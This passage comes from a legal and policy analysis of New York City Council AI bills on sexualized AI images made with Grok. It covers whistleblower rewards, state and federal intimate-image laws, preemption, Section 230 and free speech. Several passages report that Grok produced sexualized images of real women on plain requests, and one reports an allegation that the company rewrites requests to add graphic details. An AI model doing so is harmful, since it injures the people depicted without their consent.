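| 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 | Minimum in the federal program for reporting securities violations |
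| 25% | $250,000 | $750,000 | New York City's usual reward for reporting idling trucks |
| 30% | $300,000 | $700,000 | Maximum in the federal securities program |

The federal program pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so under its rules a whistleblower would get nothing from a penalty of exactly that amount. If the city imposed a $1 million penalty and then settled for $400,000, a 25% share of the amount recovered would be $100,000, compared with $250,000 for the same share of the original penalty.

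The bigger limitation is that the city can only penalize violations of laws it can enforce. An employee might prove that SpaceXAI knowingly allows users to put real women in bikinis, but if no such law prohibits that, the employee would have no penalty to share. Devin Kim, who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns, would face the same problem. The value of Intro 2605 therefore depends on what other AI laws the Council passes.

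Tomkowitz (2026) told the Council in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that the US Chamber of Commerce opposes the rewards because they might encourage speculative litigation and raise costs without making AI safer. Supporters can reply that a weak tip earns nothing, because the whistleblower is paid from penalties the city has recovered. They can also point out that insiders know about records outsiders cannot get, and may risk their careers and valuable stock by revealing them. The Chamber does support protecting employees who report real public safety concerns in good faith. That protection might matter more to many employees than an uncertain payment years later.

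### What the Office of Algorithmic Accountability can do

The Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which De La Rosa mentioned after the October 16 hearing, comes from the GUARD Act, a package of bills. The Council passed it unanimously, according to StateScoop's *New York City Council passes landmark AI oversight package*.

The New York City Council announced that the office's job is to analyze algorithmic tools used by city agencies, take account of public input and correct problems with the city's use of them. In a separate Council release, the sponsor, Jennifer Gutiérrez, said the office would also investigate complaints from the public. The rest of the package also focuses on city agencies' use of AI. One bill requires the office to list the AI systems it has assessed before agencies deploy them. Another sets minimum standards for agencies, and vLex's *New York City Local Laws* lists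 it as Local Law 193.

None of this lets the office inspect Grok just because New Yorkers use it, or fine SpaceXAI if Grok makes a sexualized image. The office could examine Grok if a city agency wanted to use it. If SpaceXAI wanted the city's business, it would then have a commercial reason to answer questions about its safeguards.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection may be a better choice. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI watchdog within the department, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. Her bill concerns systems that affect hiring, housing, credit and city services, so it would need changes to cover image tools. But the department already enforces a city ban on deceptive trade practices and can issue subpoenas. Without a new law, it could investigate whether SpaceXAI misled paying subscribers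 about Grok's safeguards. Menin used to run the city's consumer department and knows these powers well, but it now answers to Mayor Mamdani.

### New York's laws on digitally made intimate images

Section 245.15 of New York's Penal Law makes it a crime to share certain intimate images without consent. Since 2023 it has expressly covered images "created or altered by digitization". A prosecutor has to prove that:

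- The picture shows an identifiable person engaged in sexual conduct or with an intimate part exposed, meaning naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple.
- The defendant intentionally shared or published it.
- The defendant intended to harm the person's emotional, financial or physical welfare.
- The defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person did not consent to its being shared.

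The offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to 364 days in jail. Exceptions include reporting unlawful conduct, legal proceedings and sharing for a legitimate public purpose. Making a picture and keeping it private is not an offense under this section.

Section 52-c of the Civil Rights Law lets people sue anyone who discloses or publishes sexually explicit material that depicts them and was made with digital technology. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent to harm, only that the defendant knew or should have known there was no consent. Labeling the material as fake is not a defense. Consent requires a signed agreement in plain language. A court can award damages and legal fees and order the defendant to stop.

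The civil law defines sexually explicit material as part of an "audio visual work", a phrase that fits a video better than a single picture. A defendant could argue that the law does not cover a still image from Grok. A judge might reject this argument, given the law's purpose, but the Legislature could easily remove the doubt.

Both laws apply only to pictures showing nudity or sexual conduct, so they don't cover an ordinary bikini picture. The victim might still have a claim under other laws, for example if the person posting the picture was harassing her or had used her face in an advertisement.

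### The federal Take It Down Act

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. Its first part makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent. The law covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended harm or that the publication caused it, whether psychological, financial or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the victim is a minor, the rules are stricter and the maximum is three years.

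The federal crime is easier to prove than the New York crime in one respect. Somebody who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke might escape conviction under the state law if a jury believed he meant no harm, but he could still be guilty under the federal law if the picture harmed her.

The second part covers platforms. Since May 19, 2026, services that mainly host users' material have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. X is clearly covered, but Grok's own app probably is not, because its main purpose is to answer users' requests.

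The act does not require an AI developer to refuse to make the picture. Its definition of an intimate image is close to New York's, so X has no federal duty to remove a bikini picture.

### Menin's test and a stranger's post

In the first hypothetical case, Menin asks Grok for a sexualized picture of herself as a test and shows it only to the Council. In the second, a stranger makes the same picture and posts it on X. Because it is unclear from press accounts how much Menin's picture showed, the table treats the stranger's picture first as a bikini picture and then as a realistic nude. The table applies Intro 504 as if the bill had become law and Menin had sent SpaceXAI a notice.

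| Law | Menin tests Grok on herself | Stranger posts a bikini picture | Stranger posts a realistic nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penal Law 245.15 | No offense | No offense | The stranger is guilty if he meant to harm her |
| Civil Rights Law 52-c | Practically no claim | No claim | Menin can sue the stranger, if the law covers still pictures |
| Take It Down Act | No offense | No offense, and no duty to remove | The stranger is guilty if he meant to harm her or did. X must remove the picture after a valid request |
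| Intro 504 | SpaceXAI may be liable | SpaceXAI may be liable | SpaceXAI may be liable |

Consent protects Menin under all three existing laws. The federal act also has an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves. Her consent to her own test would not protect the stranger, because he never asked her. But if she had shown a nude test image at the public hearing and the stranger had copied it from the video, he could argue that she had chosen to expose it in public. That is another reason for the Council to give such images to an independent examiner.

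Under Intro 504, Menin's consent might not protect SpaceXAI. A235 excludes pictures that an official makes of herself, but the summary of Intro 504 has no such exclusion. An official could therefore send a notice, generate 100 pictures of herself and expose the company to fines of up to $250,000. The Council should add the exclusion but still allow officials to test whether a company is obeying the law.

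Under the three existing laws, the outcome depends on whether the image is published. If the stranger makes the nude but keeps it to himself, neither he nor SpaceXAI breaks any of them. New York law might likewise not cover a picture of Asato that someone made privately, even if she later found out about it.

The law is less clear when Grok itself posts the picture as a public reply on X. Section 52-c applies to companies as well as people, so Menin could argue that SpaceXAI published the nude and should have known that she had not consented. A criminal case against the company would be harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove knowledge and, under state law, intent to harm her. SpaceXAI could say that no employee had seen the picture, but that would be less convincing if she had complained and the company had left it up.

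Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that another bill in the Council's package would let New Yorkers sue AI companies when "jailbroken" tools harm them. This may not close the gap either, because the Reuters reporters who tested Grok in January mostly got their images through plain requests, and a company could argue that the tool had not been jailbroken.

### State law and the city's power to add to it

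New York's constitution lets cities pass laws to protect their residents, as long as the laws do not conflict with general state laws. A city law can also be invalid if the state has taken over regulation of the whole subject. In *People v. Diack* (2015), the state's highest court struck down a Nassau County rule on where registered sex offenders could live because the state already regulated them thoroughly.

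SpaceXAI could make the same argument about AI. The state already has laws on intimate images and, in the RAISE Act, on the safety of advanced AI. AGORA's *New York A 8808, Part MM (Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Practices Act)* (2024) summarizes a 2024 state law that covers deceptive media in elections. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) describes a law signed in March that requires transparency from AI developers and creates a state office to oversee it. Tomkowitz asked the Council to consider whether its own bills were still needed after the RAISE Act.

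Overlap alone does not make a city law invalid. Intro 2602 would require outside validation of AI systems before anyone could sell them in the city. The RAISE Act mainly covers catastrophic risks, so it is a stronger argument against that bill than against a city law on sexualized images. The state's image laws are narrow too, and supporters can argue that a city rule on making the images would add to the state's rules on sharing them.

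Local governments in New York have already acted. In 2017 the Council made it a crime to share private intimate images without consent, and the state did the same two years later. Rockland County has since made it illegal to knowingly create or share realistic fakes of people without their consent, punishable by fines or jail, according to Rockland County Times' *Improper AI Use Now Comes with Jail Time* (2025). The Rockland County Legislature's *Damaging Deepfake Act* acknowledges that federal and state laws already deal with related issues. Westchester's law also covers the creation of fakes and imitations of a person's voice, according to the Westchester County Board of Legislators' *County Executive Signs Bill into Law*. These laws are useful precedents for the Council, but their passage does not prove that a court would uphold them.

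The Legislature could end the argument by expressly barring local rules. California did this in 2025 for local laws on how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Businesses' objections and the federal government

Many businesses do not want a different AI law in every city. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) argued that a city permit system for every AI tool would hurt startups most. Tomkowitz warned that broad definitions in the bills could cover routine customer service software. These are good objections to Intro 2602, but they are much weaker against a rule on AI images that undress real people, because a startup that makes accounting software would not have to do anything to comply.

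Menin replies that cities should lead when the federal government fails to act. She told Gioino that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons, while AI has very little regulation. The city has regulated private companies' AI before. Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers automated hiring tools, was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

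EPIC, a privacy group that testified on October 5, urged the Council to address AI harms that already affect New Yorkers. Sexualized images are one such harm, and the Council could address them without settling how to prevent a catastrophe. EPIC also noted that none of the four companies' representatives could confirm that their employer had insurance against catastrophic risks.

The federal government may still try to stop the city. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a bill, but President Trump later created a Justice Department task force to sue states over such laws, Gioino reported. Colorado, the task force's first target, removed the main provisions of its AI law five weeks after the suit.

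A presidential order cannot by itself cancel a city law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicted with the Constitution or an act of Congress. But Colorado's retreat shows that a lawsuit can make a government back down before a judge rules, and a city would have fewer resources than a state to fight one.

### Platform immunity

Section 230 overrides inconsistent local laws as well as state ones, and the company could also use it in the pending lawsuits. In August 2025 a federal judge in California relied on Section 230 to strike down a state law that required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes. X was one of the companies that sued.

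Intro 504 imposes its duty on the company whose system makes the picture. This gives the city a better argument, because Section 230 does not protect a company that helped create the content. SpaceXAI would reply that the user supplied the photograph and the idea. That reply would be much weaker if SpaceXAI rewrites users' requests to add graphic details, as Asato alleges.

### Free speech and the Minnesota case

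Free speech is the most serious problem for Intro 504. In June, President Trump, Texas Governor Greg Abbott and Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor of New York, posted AI images or videos of themselves beating Governor Kathy Hochul at basketball, according to Gothamist's *Blakeman and Trump's anti-Hochul AI images are no slam dunk*. If Intro 504 covers state officials, Hochul could send a notice requiring AI companies to block such jokes. The First Amendment gives political satire very strong protection, even when it is crude. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a sexual parody of a famous preacher because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.

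Menin previously sponsored Intro 293, a bill against manipulated media that falsely depicted local candidates within 60 days of a city election. In December 2024 the city's Campaign Finance Board supported the bill's aim but said it might face First Amendment challenges, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 293* (2024). Her current election bill, described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 12* (2026), relies on disclosure of AI-made campaign material to the Board. A disclosure rule is easier to defend against such challenges than a ban, but it would do little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her.

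Supporters of Intro 504 can answer that officials should not have to put up with fake footage that voters might believe, and that the bill still lets people criticize officials in words, drawings or real photographs. But the bill applies whether or not a picture is deceptive or harmful, and a judge would probably ask why the Council had not limited it to pictures that are. The bill also looks worse because it gives politicians a veto that nobody else has.

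By July 30, 2026, xAI had sued Minnesota over what a headline linked in Calibre800's report calls a pioneering law against digital nudity. A bill that the state's legislature considered in 2025 would have barred services from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each use. The bill regulated the tool, covered everyone and applied only to realistic nudity. A narrower law of this kind would let Menin hold SpaceXAI responsible for a nude image that a stranger made in private, which New York's current laws do not, but it would not cover bikini pictures.

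Minnesota has a reasonable free speech defense for such a law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), its highest court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, even under the strictest test for laws that restrict speech. xAI could point out that the case concerned real images, which expose something private, whereas a fake reveals nothing true about a person's body. The state could reply that the harm is much the same if other people cannot tell the difference. xAI would have a stronger objection to a ban on making pictures that nobody else may ever see, because most courts that have upheld intimate image laws were ruling on publication.

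A decision by a federal court in Minnesota would not bind judges in New York. But if xAI defeated Minnesota's law on free speech grounds, even though that law is limited to realistic nudity, Intro 504 would have little chance. A victory for Minnesota would not save Intro 504, which also covers fully clothed satire, but it would encourage the Council to write a bill about intimate images of anyone in the city made without that person's consent.

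The Council could extend such a bill to bikini pictures made from uploaded photographs, but at greater legal risk. It would have to define "sexualized" clearly enough for a company to build a filter and a judge to apply the law. A fairly safe step would be to require companies to report how often their tools comply with a standard set of requests to undress people. A reporting rule can still raise free speech objections, but it would not restrict any pictures and would give the Council the failure rate it lacks.

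### No reported vote by late November

In late November, intro.nyc still listed Intro 504 as "laid over" in the Committee of the Whole, meaning the committee had heard the bill but not voted on it. Intro 2605 also came up at the October 5 hearing, and no press account reports a vote on it. If the full Council passed either bill, Mayor Mamdani could sign it, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. The Council would need 34 of its 51 votes to override a veto.

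De La Rosa's committee had prepared its follow-up letters by late October, according to The Riverdale Press, but neither the Council nor SpaceXAI appears to have published any letter or reply.
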